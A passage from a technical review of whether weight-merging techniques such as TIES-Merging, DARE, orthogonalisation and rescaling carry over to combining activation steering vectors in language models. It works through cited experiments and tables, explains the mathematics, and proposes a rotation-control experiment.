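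Trained models do favour some axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam rescales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes even if the architecture does not. In a later forum post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a 12-million-parameter model trained on short stories developed favoured axes with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) modifies Adam to do its rescaling in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminates unusually large activations. *S2D* (2026) reports that such outliers can disappear without any loss of performance, which suggests that models don't need them.

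An axis can therefore be special without representing anything a developer wants to steer. The clearest signs of favoured axes are *outlier dimensions*, a handful of coordinates with very large values. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few of them, less than 0.0001% of the model's parameters, significantly disrupted BERT-type models. But their size also correlates with how often a token occurred in training, according to research summarised in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). If such a coordinate is large in two steering vectors, it will survive trimming in both, whether or not it is related to the behaviours.

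*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* examined refusal vectors in four models and found that their entries were roughly Gaussian with heavy tails. Only one to eight entries per vector counted as outliers, so the Gaussian calculation is probably a fair guide for the thousands of other coordinates.

The argument about axes applies partly to weights too. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating the stream means rotating every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, so the entries of those matrices also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The neurons inside an MLP can be reordered but not rotated, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes. An entry in an MLP's matrix connects an arbitrary axis of the stream to a particular neuron, while a steering vector's entries refer only to the stream's arbitrary axes.

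Sign election could still work even though it depends on the axes. In Khan and colleagues' merges, election alone kept about as much of the specialists' improvements as a plain average did. Signs might also mean more in a task vector than in a steering vector, because fine-tuning usually uses Adam, which adjusts each weight separately. A contrastive steering vector is a difference of averages, computed without such a step.

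### How much of a steering vector can one remove?

Trimming has more evidence than sign election, all of it from tests that steered a single behaviour. Cheng and colleagues removed entries from refusal vectors in several ways. One method used gradients to find the coordinates that the model's choice of words was most sensitive to, and kept only those. Another dropped the smallest entries first, as TIES-Merging does, and a third dropped entries at random.

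The table shows how often a model answered harmless requests while the vector pushed it to refuse, so a low figure means the vector still worked. The models answered at least 99% of these requests without steering and 0% to 3% with the full vector.

| | Entries removed (%) | Chosen by gradient (%) | Smallest first (%) | At random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 84 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95 | 6.5 | 48.0 | 87.5 |
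| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 3.5 | 66.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 88 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 97 | 19.5 | 43.0 | 98.0 |

Across all their tests, Cheng and colleagues could remove 85% to 96% of the vectors' entries when choosing them by gradient, about 80% when choosing by size and about 40% when choosing at random, and the vectors still kept most of their effect. They take the result for random removal as a sign that the information is spread redundantly over many coordinates.

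The length that remains may explain the last two figures just as well. A Gaussian vector keeps 65% of its squared length when it loses its smallest 80% of entries, and 60% when it loses a random 40%. Both thresholds fit a rule that the vector works as long as it keeps enough of its squared length, regardless of which coordinates remain. The gradient method selects sensitive coordinates rather than large entries, so its choices may hold less of the squared length. If they do, it does better than this rule predicts.

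The result also depends on the test. Trimmed to 9 of its 3,072 entries, the Llama vector kept nearly all of its effect on one test in which the experimenters subtracted it. But when they added it, the model still answered 95.5% of harmless requests, so the vector had lost almost all of its effect.

Cheng and colleagues' perplexity figures suggest that trimming a steering vector increases its side effects, which weakens one reason to expect trimming to help when several vectors act together. The full vector raised Gemma's perplexity on general text from 12.8 to 17.6, and a version with 84% of its entries removed based on gradients raised it to 20.1. Llama showed the same pattern (12.0 without steering, 15.8 with the full vector, 17.4 with the trimmed one), as did Qwen (9.5, 11.5 and 13.2). This may be because coordinates that strongly affect refusal also strongly affect other things.

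Trimming doesn't obviously reduce overlap between vectors either. For two unrelated vectors with independent entries, the typical cosine stays at $1/\sqrt d$ after trimming, because the dot product shrinks in proportion to the squared lengths. If both vectors have their largest entries at the same coordinates, trimming can raise the cosine.

For Cheng and colleagues' three kinds of refusal vector, the important coordinates kept by gradient selection overlapped more than expected by chance at every level of trimming. Some of this overlap comes from the selection method, which scores coordinates by the model's sensitivity to them, not by the size of the vector's entries. Vectors for the same concept at the same layer should therefore get similar scores. It is unknown whether vectors for different concepts, such as politeness and brevity, would also share important coordinates.

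*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* draws a stronger conclusion from a similar experiment. In four models, steering with the largest half of the coordinates, which held 95% of the vector's squared length, had 97% to 102% of the full effect. The study presents this as a sign that refusal lies close to particular axes, but the vectors are barely more concentrated than a random vector. They needed 51% to 54% of their coordinates to reach 95% of their squared length, and a Gaussian vector would need about 55%.

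Two control experiments in the study don't change this. In one, the smallest entries alone steered weakly (at most 14% of the full effect), which is unsurprising because they held only 5% of the vector's squared length. In the other, the researchers rotated the vector at random but not the model's activations, and steering nearly stopped working. A randomly rotated vector is a different vector, so it would probably have failed even untrimmed. A test of whether the axes matter would have to choose which coordinates to keep in a rotated basis and then rotate the trimmed vector back.

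### DARE would make steering vectors longer

Cheng and colleagues dropped entries at random, as DARE does, but without its rescaling. At a drop rate of 90%, rescaling would preserve the vector's component along its original direction on average, but make the whole vector $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as long. All the extra length would be noise at right angles to the original.

Much of this noise cancels in later layers, as it does with weights. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated direction would typically pick up an error of about $3/\sqrt{4096}$, or 5%, of the original vector's length. Normalisation is a bigger concern, because the noise makes the stream longer. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the steering vector is orthogonal to it with length 5. The steered stream then has length 11.2. The vector's length is 0.45 of that, and the original stream's is 0.89. After DARE, the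 steered stream has length 18.7, and these ratios fall to 0.27 for the useful part of the vector and 0.53 for the original stream.

Nor would DARE remove interference, since to first order it only adds noise, just as it does to task vectors.

### A vote among examples instead of behaviours

The steering method closest to sign election takes a vote among examples of a single behaviour. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) start from pairs of good and bad answers. For each coordinate, they count how many pairs have the higher activation in the good answer and how many have it in the bad one. A coordinate scores well if nearly all pairs agree. Each pair has one vote regardless of the size of its difference, whereas TIES-Merging gives larger values more weight.

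Their method, AUSteer, then picks at most 100 coordinates across the whole model, in the outputs of either attention heads or MLPs. It doesn't add a fixed vector to them. It multiplies each chosen activation by a factor that depends on how the vote went:

$$\hat x_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is positive if the good answers usually had the higher activation and negative otherwise, and it is larger the more the pairs agreed. These are average accuracies on five tests of common sense and mathematics:

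| | Llama 2 7B Chat (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.0 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 58.5 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| AUSteer, attention heads | 59.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| AUSteer, MLPs | 61.3 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

AUSteer changed at most 100 activations, compared with about 4,000 for contrastive activation addition, and did better in every model. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that any block of activations mixes helpful and harmful coordinates. In one attention head of the Llama model, changing a single coordinate raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 74.5%, a larger gain than either of two methods that steered whole heads. That coordinate was the best of about 32 they tried, so part of the gain was probably luck.

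In further tests on the Gemma model, choosing coordinates at random instead of by sign vote lowered the average from 84.0% to 79.1%, so the choice of coordinates matters. But choosing them by the size of the activation difference lowered it only to 83.1%. Replacing the multiplication with a fixed addition lowered it further, to 82.1%. That version is the nearest to a trimmed steering vector, and it scored one point higher than the full contrastive vector. However, the two were applied in different parts of the model, so the one-point difference may not be due to trimming.

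*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar vote in models that generate sound and adds the resulting scores to the activations as a sparse steering vector. In both studies, a sign is trustworthy because many examples of the same behaviour share it. TIES-Merging instead takes the vote across different tasks, and opposite signs for politeness and brevity don't show that either sign is wrong.

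Trimming steering vectors by a vote among examples might therefore work better than trimming by size alone. An entry can be large because a few unusual prompts produced a huge difference, and a vote would make that visible. Entries would still be selected along the stream's given axes, so the problem of rotation remains.

### Trimming in a basis of features

If the stream's own axes mean little, one could trim along more meaningful ones, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B this way. For each behaviour, they selected the features that were active on some examples of the behaviour but none of its opposite, and a second set for which the reverse was true. While the model ran, they raised the first set, turned off the second and converted the result back into an ordinary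 activation.

This study did combine behaviours. He and colleagues steered for safety, fairness and truthfulness separately and then for all three together, with 200 prompts for each. They compared their method with a plain sum of contrastive steering vectors. In each pair of figures below, the first is for one behaviour alone and the second for all three:

| | No steering | Sum of contrastive vectors | Sparse features |
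|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 94.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 100 / 98.0 |
| Fairness score | 0.825 | 0.958 / 0.897 | 0.965 / 0.944 |
| Truthfulness score | 0.867 | 0.947 / 0.907 | 0.973 / 0.933 |
| Grammar errors per 100 tokens | 0.87 | 1.18 / 1.40 | 0.95 / 1.12 |

Combined contrastive vectors kept 40% to 54% of the improvement that each behaviour showed when steered alone, while combined sparse features kept 62% to 85% and produced text with fewer grammar errors. This is the best available evidence that some form of trimming helps steering vectors combine, though the safety figures differ by only four prompts out of 200.

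Sparsity may not be the reason, because the feature method also turns features off. This changes the activation by an amount that depends on the input, whereas the contrastive vectors add the same shift everywhere. A fairer comparison would convert the chosen features into one fixed vector per behaviour and add those vectors.

Sign conflicts would be easier to interpret in this basis, because each would be a feature that one behaviour raises and another turns off. A developer could look up what the feature responds to before deciding which behaviour to prioritise, though He and colleagues give no rule for such cases. Using features doesn't remove overlap either. There are far more features than the stream has dimensions, so two behaviours can use entirely different features and still push the stream in similar directions.

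A steering vector designed to raise one feature and leave all others unchanged can lose most of its intended effect. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) fits a linear formula that predicts how any steering vector will change every feature. Using a pseudoinverse to solve the formula for a vector that changes only the target feature gave an average score of 0.12 over nine steering goals. A simpler method scored 0.36. It takes the direction that most raises the target feature and subtracts the changes that steering tends to cause regardless of the vector. For steering towards London, the scores were 0.07 and 0.54. The pseudoinverse did worse perhaps because the formula is only approximate and an exact solution magnifies its errors.

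### The experiment that would decide it

A direct test would need only a few steering vectors and a model small enough to run many times. Subbiah and colleagues' materials would suit it, because they built vectors for 36 writing preferences and scored each text for the preferences and for coherence. The preferences come in sets meant to go together, such as sarcasm, hyperbole, an informal tone and the third person.

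The experimenter would rescale the vectors to equal length and combine them by a plain sum, by trimming alone, by sign election alone (once with a mean and once with a sum) and by full TIES-Merging. DARE would need several random draws. For each method, the experimenter should use the highest strength that keeps the text coherent, chosen on separate prompts with the same number of trials per method. Some of these preferences hardly respond to steering, so scoring each vector on its own would show whether a weak effect in the combination comes from interference or from the vector itself.

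The most informative control is a random rotation. For a rotation $Q$ and a merging rule $T$, the experimenter would compute

$$v_{\text{merged}} = Q^\top\, T(Qv_1, \dots, Qv_n)$$

and add the result to the unmodified model. A plain sum gives the same vector for every $Q$, while trimming and sign election give a different one each time. With 19 random rotations, the model's own axes would come first by luck only one time in 20.

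If the rule does no better in the model's own axes than in the rotated ones, the choice of coordinates contributes nothing, and any gain over the sum must come from something else, such as a better vector length. If it does better than in the rotated axes but doesn't beat the sum, the model's axes carry some information, but not enough to make up for the entries the rule discards. Only a result better than both would show that sign election or trimming works on steering vectors for the reason its designers intended.

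A win could still come from a few outlier dimensions, so the test should also run without them. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) flags a coordinate as an outlier if the matching row or column of an attention matrix is more than four standard deviations longer than average, and counts it as persistent if this happens in at least three layers.

The same control would work for merged weights. Rotating the original model and its fine-tuned copies together doesn't change their outputs, but it changes the merged model that TIES-Merging produces. If merging worked just as well in rotated axes as in the original ones, the signs of individual weights would matter less than the design of TIES-Merging implies.

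## Do orthogonalising and rescaling work in both spaces?

Orthogonalising vectors (making them perpendicular) and rescaling them (changing their lengths) depend only on dot products, which stay the same when the axes rotate. Sign election gives different results when the axes rotate, so orthogonalising and rescaling are better candidates for use on both weights and activations.

### What orthogonalising removes

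Take two steering vectors of length 1, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose cosine is 0.6. The part of $v$ that lies along $u$ is $(0.6, 0)$. Projecting $u$ out of $v$ deletes that part:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u = (0, 0.8)$$

The calculation is the same whether the shared part is a harmful side effect or something both behaviours need. Suppose $u$ makes a model empathetic, $v$ makes it casual, and the shared part makes it friendly. A developer who adds $u$ and $v'$ still gets the friendliness once, from $u$, but one who uses $v'$ alone gets a casual tone without the friendliness.

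Steering a model away from sycophancy can also make it less warm. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) subtracted a sycophancy vector from Llama 2 7B Chat. The model then preferred the sycophantic answer on 46.0% of questions, down from 85.0%, but its preference for the warm answer also fell, from 61.5% to 26.5%.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied two behaviours that are even harder to separate. A model may change its answer because a user merely objects, or because the user supplies evidence. The steering directions for these behaviours were positively aligned. Orthogonalising them before steering made the effect only modestly more selective, and the improvement varied by model. Fine-tuning also failed to separate the behaviours. Training Llama 3.1 8B to resist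 pressure made it yield less often on a fact-checking test, by 32.9 points, but it also corrected its mistakes less often when shown evidence, by 53.7 points. The overlap seems to come from the behaviours themselves, so a purely geometric repair may not help much.

### Order, and a method that avoids it

The Gram-Schmidt method takes vectors one by one and removes from each its overlap with the earlier ones, so the first vector stays whole and the later ones get shorter. In the example, the second vector keeps 80% of its length. Ogasawara and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.87 between vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. At that cosine, the second vector would keep only 49%. The shortening can build up over many vectors. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) applied Gram-Schmidt to twelve closely related text embeddings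 and found the results too distorted to interpret.

*Symmetric orthogonalisation* treats all the vectors alike. Put them in the columns of a matrix $S$ and let $G = S^\top S$, the table of their dot products. As *LOCU* (2026) explains, the new vectors are the columns of

$$E = S\,G^{-1/2}$$

and the order of the columns makes no difference. *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) adds that no other set of orthogonal unit vectors is closer to the originals. For the example, the sums are:

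| Method | Sum | Dot product with $u$ | Dot product with $v$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.79 |
| $u$ projected out of $v$ | (1, 0.8) | 1 | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| $v$ projected out of $u$ | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Symmetric | (1.26, 0.63) | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.41 |

The symmetric result points in exactly the same direction as the plain sum. For any two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$, the orthogonalised vectors add up to

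$$\frac{u + v}{\sqrt{1 + c}}$$

So when two vectors of equal length are added at equal strength, symmetric orthogonalisation is equivalent to changing the strength. No other fixed vector can do better by this measure. The unit vector that maximises the smaller of its dot products with $u$ and $v$ lies halfway between them, and both dot products equal $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. That is 0.85 for the casual and empathetic tones (cosine 0.46) and 0.52 for concise and expert (cosine −0.45).

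Orthogonalising is more useful when there are more vectors. Suppose two vectors are near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.9 and a third is orthogonal to both. In a plain sum, the duplicates together contribute a length of 1.95, against 1 for the third vector. Symmetric orthogonalisation reduces the 1.95 to 1.41. Projection is also useful when a developer wants one behaviour without another. The vector $u - 0.6v = (0.64, -0.48)$ has a dot product of zero with $v$, but it pushes less strongly along $u$.

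### Orthogonalising merged weights

Task Singular Vectors, one of the direction-based merging methods that did well on image models, uses symmetric orthogonalisation. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) describes the step as collecting the directions from all the tasks in one matrix $S$, writing it as $S = U\Sigma V^\top$ by singular value decomposition, and keeping $UV^\top$. This is identical to the formula above, because substituting $S = U\Sigma V^\top$ there gives $SG^{-1/2} = UV^\top$. Orthogonalising can do more here than change the overall strength, because a weight matrix contributes many directions per task, with overlaps of different sizes.

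Other methods adjust the task vectors themselves. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) slightly adjusts LoRA updates to bring them closer to orthogonal, without training data. The specialists' own performance stayed stable and merged accuracy rose. *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement* (2024) reports that merged image models improved as the cosines between their adjusted task vectors fell.

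Orthogonalising whole task vectors does not always prevent interference. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) argues that each vector mixes several capabilities, which can still interact after orthogonalisation. Iurada and colleagues' condition for avoiding interference also requires more than orthogonal task vectors.

### ORBIT: one rotation for several behaviours

Ghasemi and colleagues proposed ORBIT because a plain sum of steering vectors suffers from both unequal lengths and opposing directions. ORBIT gives each behaviour a plane, spanned by its contrastive vector and by the main direction in which the individual example pairs differ beyond that average. It then finds an orthonormal basis for the space containing all the planes and splits each activation $h$ into a part inside that space, $h_{\text{in}}$, and a part outside it, $h_\perp$. If $b_k$ is behaviour $k$'s contrastive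 vector scaled to length 1, then

$$r = \sum_k \max(0, -h \cdot b_k)\, b_k, \qquad h' = h_\perp + \|h_{\text{in}}\|\,\frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

The first formula ignores any behaviour the activation already favours and weights the others by how strongly the activation opposes them. The second turns the inside part towards the resulting target without changing its length. If no behaviour needs correcting, the activation does not change.

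ORBIT's target $r$ is a weighted sum of the original behaviour vectors, which it doesn't orthogonalise, even though the O in its name stands for "orthogonal". Opposing vectors still make $r$ shorter, but dividing by $\|r\|$ cancels the shortening.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared methods on five conversational tones and on five traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). A language model scored how strongly each text showed the intended behaviours, from 0 to 10. These are the averages over all pairs:

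| | No steering | Contrastive sum | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tones | 5.07 | 6.00 | 5.05 | 6.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, traits | 1.66 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |

ORBIT scored highest in every row, and its text was at least as coherent as text from the contrastive sum. With three tones, the sum scored slightly higher in two of the three models.

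Much of ORBIT's advantage is unrelated to combining behaviours, since it also did better with a single one. A fairer measure of interference is how much of the single-behaviour gain each method kept when behaviours were combined. For pairs of traits in Llama 3.2 3B, ORBIT kept 89% and the sum kept 59%. For pairs of tones, ORBIT kept 38% and the sum kept 34%, so ORBIT barely reduced interference there.

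The source of the gains is also unclear. ORBIT acts at every layer and the contrastive sum at only one, and Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that this difference explains ORBIT's success on traits like deception. The full method also includes a "boost", which adds a vector for each behaviour after the rotation. By their formulas, this is the ordinary contrastive vector, added more strongly to activations that oppose the behaviour. For pairs of traits in Qwen2.5, the score was 2.13 with the contrastive sum at zero strength, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with the boost, so most of the improvement came from adding vectors.

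Concise and expert should be the pair that most needs a joint rotation, since their vectors point in partly opposite directions. ORBIT's joint rotation raised their average score from 6.63 to 7.03, but rotating towards each tone separately and averaging the two changes gave 6.91. All the single-tone scores are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on only 16 texts. ORBIT had a clearer advantage for empathy and sycophancy, where it raised sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44, while no simpler combination of rotations got above 2.00.

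ORBIT's first step resembles the weight-merging method KnOTS, which also builds a shared set of directions. The choice of basis matters in KnOTS because a method like TIES-Merging then works on the coordinates. ORBIT needs only the space those directions span, so any basis for it would do. ORBIT resembles *Orthogonal Model Merging* (2026) mostly in name. That method extracts a fixed rotation from each fine-tuned model and merges the rotations, while ORBIT's change depends on the activation it is applied to. Ghasemi and colleagues cite no research on merging.

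### A transformation that leaves the vectors alone

Ogasawara and colleagues change the coordinate system instead. They write the part of an activation $x$ that lies in the span of the steering vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ as a combination of these vectors, with coordinates $z_1(x), \dots, z_k(x)$. The vectors are the axes of the new system, so they count as orthogonal in it. The developer edits the coordinates and converts the result back to the original system.

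If the developer *adds* an amount $a$ to coordinate $j$, however, converting back gives exactly $x + a u_j$, the same as plain addition. Ogasawara and colleagues still report a benefit from adding in the new coordinates. When they reduced sycophancy and increased warmth together, the model preferred the warm answer on 30.0% of questions with plain addition and 42.0% with addition in the new coordinates, both well below the 61.5% without steering. By their own formulas, a gain like this must come from different steering strengths, not from orthogonality.

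The transformation does make a difference when the developer *sets* each coordinate to a target $t_j$. The result is then

$$x + \sum_j \big(t_j - z_j(x)\big)\, u_j$$

This is still a sum of the original vectors, but the strengths now depend on the activation. Order does not matter in the new coordinates, whereas without the transformation, setting the projections one after another changes the ones already set. In the earlier example, starting from zero and setting the projection onto $u$ to 1 and then the projection onto $v$ to 1 gives $(1.24, 0.32)$, whose projection onto $u$ is 1.24.

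To test this, Ogasawara and colleagues measured how far they could move one trait while holding a second at its low or high setting. A wider range means more control. The first column is the average over ten combinations of correlated traits, and the other two cover six of them:

| | Llama 2 7B Chat, answer scores (low / high) | Generated text, scored 0 to 10 (low / high) | Qwen3 8B, answer scores (low / high) |
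|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.55 / 1.79 | 1.95 / 2.79 | 0.54 / 0.62 |
| Setting one after another | 3.22 / 3.04 | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.30 |
| Setting in new coordinates | 3.22 / 3.51 | 2.24 / 3.29 | 0.69 / 0.38 |

On Llama's answer scores, nearly all the improvement came from setting values instead of adding. In generated text, setting traits one after another hardly worked, but the new coordinates beat plain addition by 0.3 to 0.5 points. In Qwen3, the method did worse than plain addition when the second trait was high.

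This method and Task Singular Vectors both use the term "orthogonal", but they have little mathematics in common. Task Singular Vectors uses symmetric orthogonalisation, which changes the directions that go into the merged weights, whereas this method leaves the direction of every steering vector unchanged. Ogasawara and colleagues relate their method to work on removing bias from word embeddings, not to merging.

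### Learning to avoid conflict

MAT-Steer, the method in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learns its vectors instead of repairing contrastive ones. For each attribute $t$ it trains a vector $\theta_t$ and a gate $G_t$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the vector each token receives:

$$a' = a + \sum_t G_t(a)\,\theta_t$$

It then restores the activation's original length. The main training goal is to make activations from bad answers resemble those from good ones. Further penalties keep the gates closed on activations that are already good and limit how many vectors act on a token. A penalty on the squared cosines between vectors pushes them towards orthogonality.

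With vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, MAT-Steer raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on all three tests, including from 49.9% to 61.9% on truthfulness. Orthogonality seems to have contributed little. Training with the main goal alone gave 53.8% on truthfulness. Adding the orthogonality penalty raised this to 54.4%, whereas limiting the number of active vectors raised it to 56.7%. Without the length correction, the full method reached 59.9%. These tests don't measure how much accuracy the full method would lose without orthogonality.

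The orthogonality penalty has the same mathematical aim as merging methods that reduce the cosines between task vectors. The gates have no counterpart in an ordinary merge, which produces one fixed set of weights. The study uses merging only as a baseline, by averaging LoRAs.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, question the sum itself. If attributes interact non-linearly, no choice of fixed vectors and strengths will combine them properly. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small neural network to recognise all the attributes from an activation. During generation, it moves the activation in the direction that most raises the network's scores for the desired attributes:

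$$a' = a + \alpha\,\nabla_a\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(a)$$

where $g_k$ is the score for attribute $k$. The direction changes with the activation, which a fixed vector can't do. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a single step still averages one direction per attribute, and those directions can cancel. Only repeated steps depart from this, and the main experiments used one.

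Oozeer and colleagues measured success with a separate classifier on the model's last layer. For pairs of tones, K-Steering raised the probability of the intended tones by 0.21 in OLMo 2 7B and 0.17 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 for averaged contrastive vectors. In Mistral 7B the averaged vectors did better, raising it by 0.12 compared with 0.09 for K-Steering. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested K-Steering, it barely changed the text, but they used a smaller network and trained it for 5 passes over the data instead of 30. These results therefore don't settle whether to abandon sums. K-Steering grew out of research on jailbreaks, and none of the merging methods described here closely resembles it.

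### One scale or several

Merging usually applies one scale, $\lambda$, to the whole sum. *Data-Aware Model Merging in the Essential Subspace for Multi-Task Knowledge Aggregation* (2026), for instance, picks a single value on held-out data. Steering formulas usually give each vector its own $\alpha$. When the vectors overlap, the best value for one depends on the others, so tuning each separately may miss the best combination. Trying every combination of 20 values for three vectors would take 8,000 runs, compared with 20 for a single shared scale.

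For their contrastive baseline, Oozeer and colleagues average the vectors and search for one $\alpha$ per combination, which plays the same role as $\lambda$ in merging. The likeness is mathematical, but they present their search procedure as new and don't derive it from merging. A single scale can't correct an imbalance between the vectors, so it works best when they already have comparable strength.

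Equal length doesn't guarantee comparable strength, so Ogasawara and colleagues rescale by effect. For each vector they find the interval of $\alpha$ over which the behaviour rises steadily, then relabel its ends −1 and 1. For the power-seeking vector the interval ran from about −0.6 to 0.5 times its original length, and beyond 0.5 the behaviour weakened again. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by steering against bias and toxicity and for truthfulness, all at once:

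| | Bias test (%) | Toxicity test (%) | Truthfulness test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain sum, original lengths | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Plain sum, rescaled | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
| Setting one after another | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Setting in new coordinates | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Rescaling undid most of the damage on the first two tests and about half on the third, but the rescaled sum still did worse than no steering. Setting values helped far more, although using the orthogonalising coordinates with this method made the results slightly worse.

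Too large a scale is harmful in both spaces. It lowers a merged model's accuracy and makes a steered model's text less coherent. When Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors to Qwen2.5, coherence (out of 100) was 90.1 at half their reference strength, 45.8 at full strength and 6.0 at double. The trait scores did not rise with strength. When they doubled ORBIT's boost, coherence fell less, from 82.2 to 56.6.

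The usual rules for choosing the scale also differ. Merging researchers choose $\lambda$ by task performance, whereas Oozeer and colleagues choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the text coherent, assuming that a larger $\alpha$ produces more of the behaviour. The power-seeking vector is a counterexample, since its effect peaked and then declined. Steering researchers could avoid this mistake by following merging practice and choosing $\alpha$ by measured behaviour, with coherence as a limit.

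## Do behaviours combine better as weight changes or as steering vectors?

A developer who wants several behaviours at once can merge weight changes, add steering vectors, or merge the weight changes first and then convert the result into steering vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) tried the third option in *First-Order Steering*, which includes the most direct comparison so far between combining behaviours in weights and combining them in activations.

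### From weight changes to vectors

Suppose that a developer has trained one LoRA per behaviour and merges them by task arithmetic, with a separate strength $s_k$ for each. A weight matrix then becomes

$$W(s) = W_0 + \sum_k s_k\,\Delta W_k$$

Let $h(x, s)$ be the output of one layer for an input $x$. Expanding it around zero strength gives

$$h(x,s) = h(x,0) + \sum_k s_k\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}(x,0) + \frac12 \sum_{j,k} s_j s_k\,\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial s_j\,\partial s_k}(x,0) + \dots$$

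First-order steering keeps only the linear terms. Each one is a strength times a vector in the residual stream, which is what a steering vector contributes, except that this vector still depends on the input. Kunda and colleagues remove the dependence by averaging over $M$ prompts:

$$v_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}(x_m, 0)$$

Of all fixed vectors, $v_k$ has the smallest average squared distance from the individual shifts. To combine behaviours, one adds the vectors $s_k v_k$, where $s_k$ is the strength of behaviour $k$. The method has a natural scale because a strength of 1 corresponds to the full LoRA, whereas experimenters have to find the strength of a contrastive vector by trial.

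The discarded terms include the interaction between behaviours. To isolate it for two behaviours, compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects:

$$h(s_1,s_2) - h(s_1,0) - h(0,s_2) + h(0,0) = s_1 s_2\,\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial s_1\,\partial s_2} + \dots$$

Everything that depends on only one behaviour cancels on the left-hand side. The terms with $j \neq k$ are therefore interactions between behaviours, and those with $j = k$ describe how one behaviour's effect departs from linearity as its strength grows.

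A toy layer shows both errors. Let it multiply its input by two weights in turn, each equal to 1, and let each behaviour raise one of them:

$$(1+s_1)(1+s_2)\,x = x + s_1x + s_2x + s_1s_2x$$

With $x = 1$ and both behaviours at full strength, the output is 4, but the linear terms give 3. Averaging each behaviour's shift over prompts adds a second error. If the prompts have $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, the average shift per behaviour is 2, so steering gives 5 and 7, while the merged weights give 4 and 12.

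Leaving out the interaction doesn't prevent interference. The missing term may have been useful, and the vectors can still interact in later layers.

### Bounding the error

Kunda and colleagues derive a bound for each error. Let $H_i$ be the Hessian of activation $i$, meaning its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the strengths. The discarded terms then have a length of at most

$$\frac12\,\|s\|^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sup \|H_i\|_F$$

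where $d$ is the number of activation dimensions, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the overall size of a matrix, and the supremum covers all strengths on the line from zero to $s$. One behaviour at full strength has $\|s\|^2 = 1$ and three have $\|s\|^2 = 3$, so for Hessians of the same size the bound triples.

The mean squared error from the averaging step is at most $L^2Q^2/2$, where $L$ is the largest distance between two inputs in the sample and $Q$ is an upper bound on how quickly the shifts change with the input. In a purely linear layer, the shift is $\Delta W_k x$, so there is no interaction and averaging is the only source of error. $Q$ is then the size of the weight changes.

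Both bounds apply to activations at one layer, not to the model's output. The first is probably loose because it adds up worst cases over thousands of coordinates. Kunda and colleagues present the Hessian's size as an indicator of steering accuracy, but they report no measured values, so their results don't show whether a smaller Hessian goes with better steering.

### HeRD-Merging

Their merging method, HeRD-Merging, adds a correction for each group of behaviours that are active together:

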